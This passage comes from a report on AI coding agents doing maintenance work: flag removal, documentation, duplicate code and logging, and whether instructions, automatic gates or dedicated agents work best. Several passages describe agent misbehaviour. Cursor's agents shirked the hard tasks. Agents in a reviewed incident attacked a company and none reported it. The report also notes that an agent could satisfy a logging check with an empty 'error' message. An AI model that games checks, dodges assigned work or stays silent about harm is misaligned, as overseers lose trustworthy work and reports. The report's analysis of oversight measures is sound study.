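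A flag's default value in the code often differs from its live value, so the system looked up the live value and an engineer confirmed it before any agent edited the code. Each agent had its own copy of the files, because agents sharing a copy in early trials had corrupted one another's changes. The 50 cases include only removals that went ahead after an engineer's confirmation, so they don't show how often engineers stopped a removal.

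Agents have also revived a neglected volunteer project. *AI made open source fun again* (2026) describes WP Document Revisions, a plugin that manages documents on more than 2,000 websites, including the intranet of the UK Ministry of Justice. Ben Balter started it in 2011 but made only seven commits (saved sets of changes) in 2023 and four in 2024. In 2026, up to early November, the project had 756 commits, more than in any earlier year, and Balter's agents made 478 of them. Balter read every change. He concludes that projects die when catching up takes more effort than ignoring them.

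Commit counts measure activity, and an agent can split one improvement into many commits. Balter's chart also shows how hard it is to tell agents from people in such records. He counts every commit from his own account since May 2025 as AI work, but a study that relied on account names would have credited those commits to him.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project at Anthropic in which some agents did upkeep while others built the program. The 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run) in two weeks, for about $20,000. Agents often write new code for something the program can already do, so Carlini gave one agent the job of merging duplicate code. Another worked on documentation, and another looked for structural changes that would improve the code's quality. Every agent was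 also told to keep README and progress files up to date, because each new session started with no memory of the project. A script saved the output of every session, so basic logging didn't depend on the agents.

The compiler can build the Linux kernel. Carlini rates its code as reasonable but far below an expert's. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed it independently and likened it to "a competent textbook implementation", as Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler*. Neither judgment is specifically about the duplicate code or the documentation, and Carlini didn't run a second team without the upkeep roles. The project therefore shows that a team with such roles can finish, but not how much the roles helped.

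### When agents avoid the hard work instead

Agents at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, instead left difficult work undone. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the company first gave all its agents equal status and let them choose tasks through a shared file. The agents made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts of the project. This shows that agents do not always take the important work and leave the minor chores to others.

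The agents also neglected some chores. They had to lock the shared file before changing it, and they often forgot to release the lock or held it too long. Twenty agents then got through about as much work as two or three. Releasing a lock is a clear example of cleanup, since it takes almost no effort and benefits only the other agents. Lin doesn't describe the small changes in detail, so some of them may have been useful upkeep.

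In a group without assigned roles, a hard task can resemble upkeep, because whoever takes it on risks failure and conflicts with other agents' changes, while everyone benefits if it succeeds. Cursor addressed this by making some agents planners, each responsible for planning a part of the project, and others workers, each with a single task to complete. According to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, each worker also had to give its planner a note with its findings, its concerns and any departures from the plan, so every worker's assignment included a form of documentation.

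Reporting an incident is upkeep too, because it mostly protects others. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, covers a group of OpenAI agents that attacked another company. Anderson finds no evidence so far that any agent in the group tried to report or stop it, but adds that the agents had probably begun to misbehave before they joined.

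### Which work gets recorded and published

People probably give agents work that they expect them to do well, which makes assigned upkeep look easier than it is. Documentation may be the most common subject partly because a mistake in it seldom breaks anything. Watanabe and colleagues also classified the purpose of merged pull requests only, so the table leaves out upkeep that a project rejected.

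The logging study and the study by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues both draw on AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, so they aren't fully independent. Both cover only popular repositories, where reviewers may demand more than in private projects. Neither includes upkeep for which nobody opened a pull request.

Most of the accounts of assigned upkeep come from people with an interest in the result. DoorDash's engineers judged a system they had built, Carlini works for the company that makes the model, and Cursor sells the kind of agent that Lin describes. Companies can also choose which projects to write about, and a failed attempt to have agents clean up a codebase would probably never become a paper. DoorDash's 90 percent success rate is therefore better evidence that such a system can work than of how well the next one will. The failures in these accounts deserve more trust,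 because the companies had little to gain by inventing them. Still, they come from a few projects, and only DoorDash gives precise figures for its failures.

### A written instruction, an automatic gate or an assigned agent

Written instructions are the easiest remedy, but agents follow them unevenly. An instruction to leave other agents' resources alone stopped all the unrequested favours in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, while agents followed only a third of the logging requests in issues. Wording may be part of the reason. Lin found that a prohibition such as "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than a reminder to finish (a TODO is a note in the code about unfinished work). Lin also warns that agents given a list of specific duties tend to neglect anything not on it, much as workers in the multitask model neglect unmeasured work.

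DoorDash instructed its agents to make sure that tests ran at least 95 percent of the lines they had changed. It also enforced this rule with an automatic gate, a program that blocks a change until it passes a check, so the instruction and the gate can be roughly compared. The agents met the standard in 44 of 50 removals. In the other six they had miscalculated, and the gate caught every one. The agents then added the missing tests when asked.

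But 13 of the 19 removals that needed a revision or an engineer's help had passed the gate at the first attempt, and people found the faults. A gate can detect only faults that a program can recognize. Ouatiti and colleagues recommend automatic checks for logging. Such a check could require a log statement wherever the code handles an error, but an agent could satisfy it with a message that says only "error".

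Gates can also be too strict for a large group. When Cursor required the whole program to be correct before every commit, one small mistake could hold up everyone. Many agents left their own tasks to fix the same fault and got in one another's way. Suppose one commit in 100, at random, introduces a fault that takes six minutes to fix. At Cursor's peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, ten faults would arise every hour, and the code would be free of them only 37 percent of the time. With five agents each making one commit an hour, the code would work 99.5 percent of the time. Cursor decided to tolerate a few faults, and Lin suggests having an agent fix a separate copy before each release. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady but gives no figures.

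Carlini had a better experience with a gate. Near the end of the compiler project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks to keep faulty changes out. A gate can only block bad repairs, though, and the agents still could not overcome some of the compiler's remaining limitations, partly because their attempts kept breaking other things.

An assigned agent is the most expensive of the three remedies, and it suits problems that build up and take judgment to find, such as old flags or duplicate code. It needs enough capacity for the group it serves. Cursor once had an agent that checked and combined everyone's work, but removed the role when hundreds of workers were waiting for it. The safety lead in the sepsis experiments looked after only eight coders.

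An owner can also reward such an agent for how useful its work is to others. Singh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Librarian Agents*, trained an agent to organize a collection of documents before another agent answered questions about them. The organizing agent's reward depended on whether the answers were correct, not on how many pages it produced. On a set of research questions, this arrangement scored 33 percentage points higher than the best existing method. The organizing agent could delete its own summaries but never the original documents, a precaution that would also suit cleanup agents. This was a laboratory test on a fixed collection of documents, whereas code keeps changing.

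The omissions in the online shop need different remedies. A gate could catch the leftover access key and the five-cent discount, because a program can detect them. The reason for the switch to cents is harder to recover later, so the refund agent needs an instruction to record the change and its reason in a hand-off note, as Cursor's workers do. A gate could check that the note exists, but not that it mentions cents.
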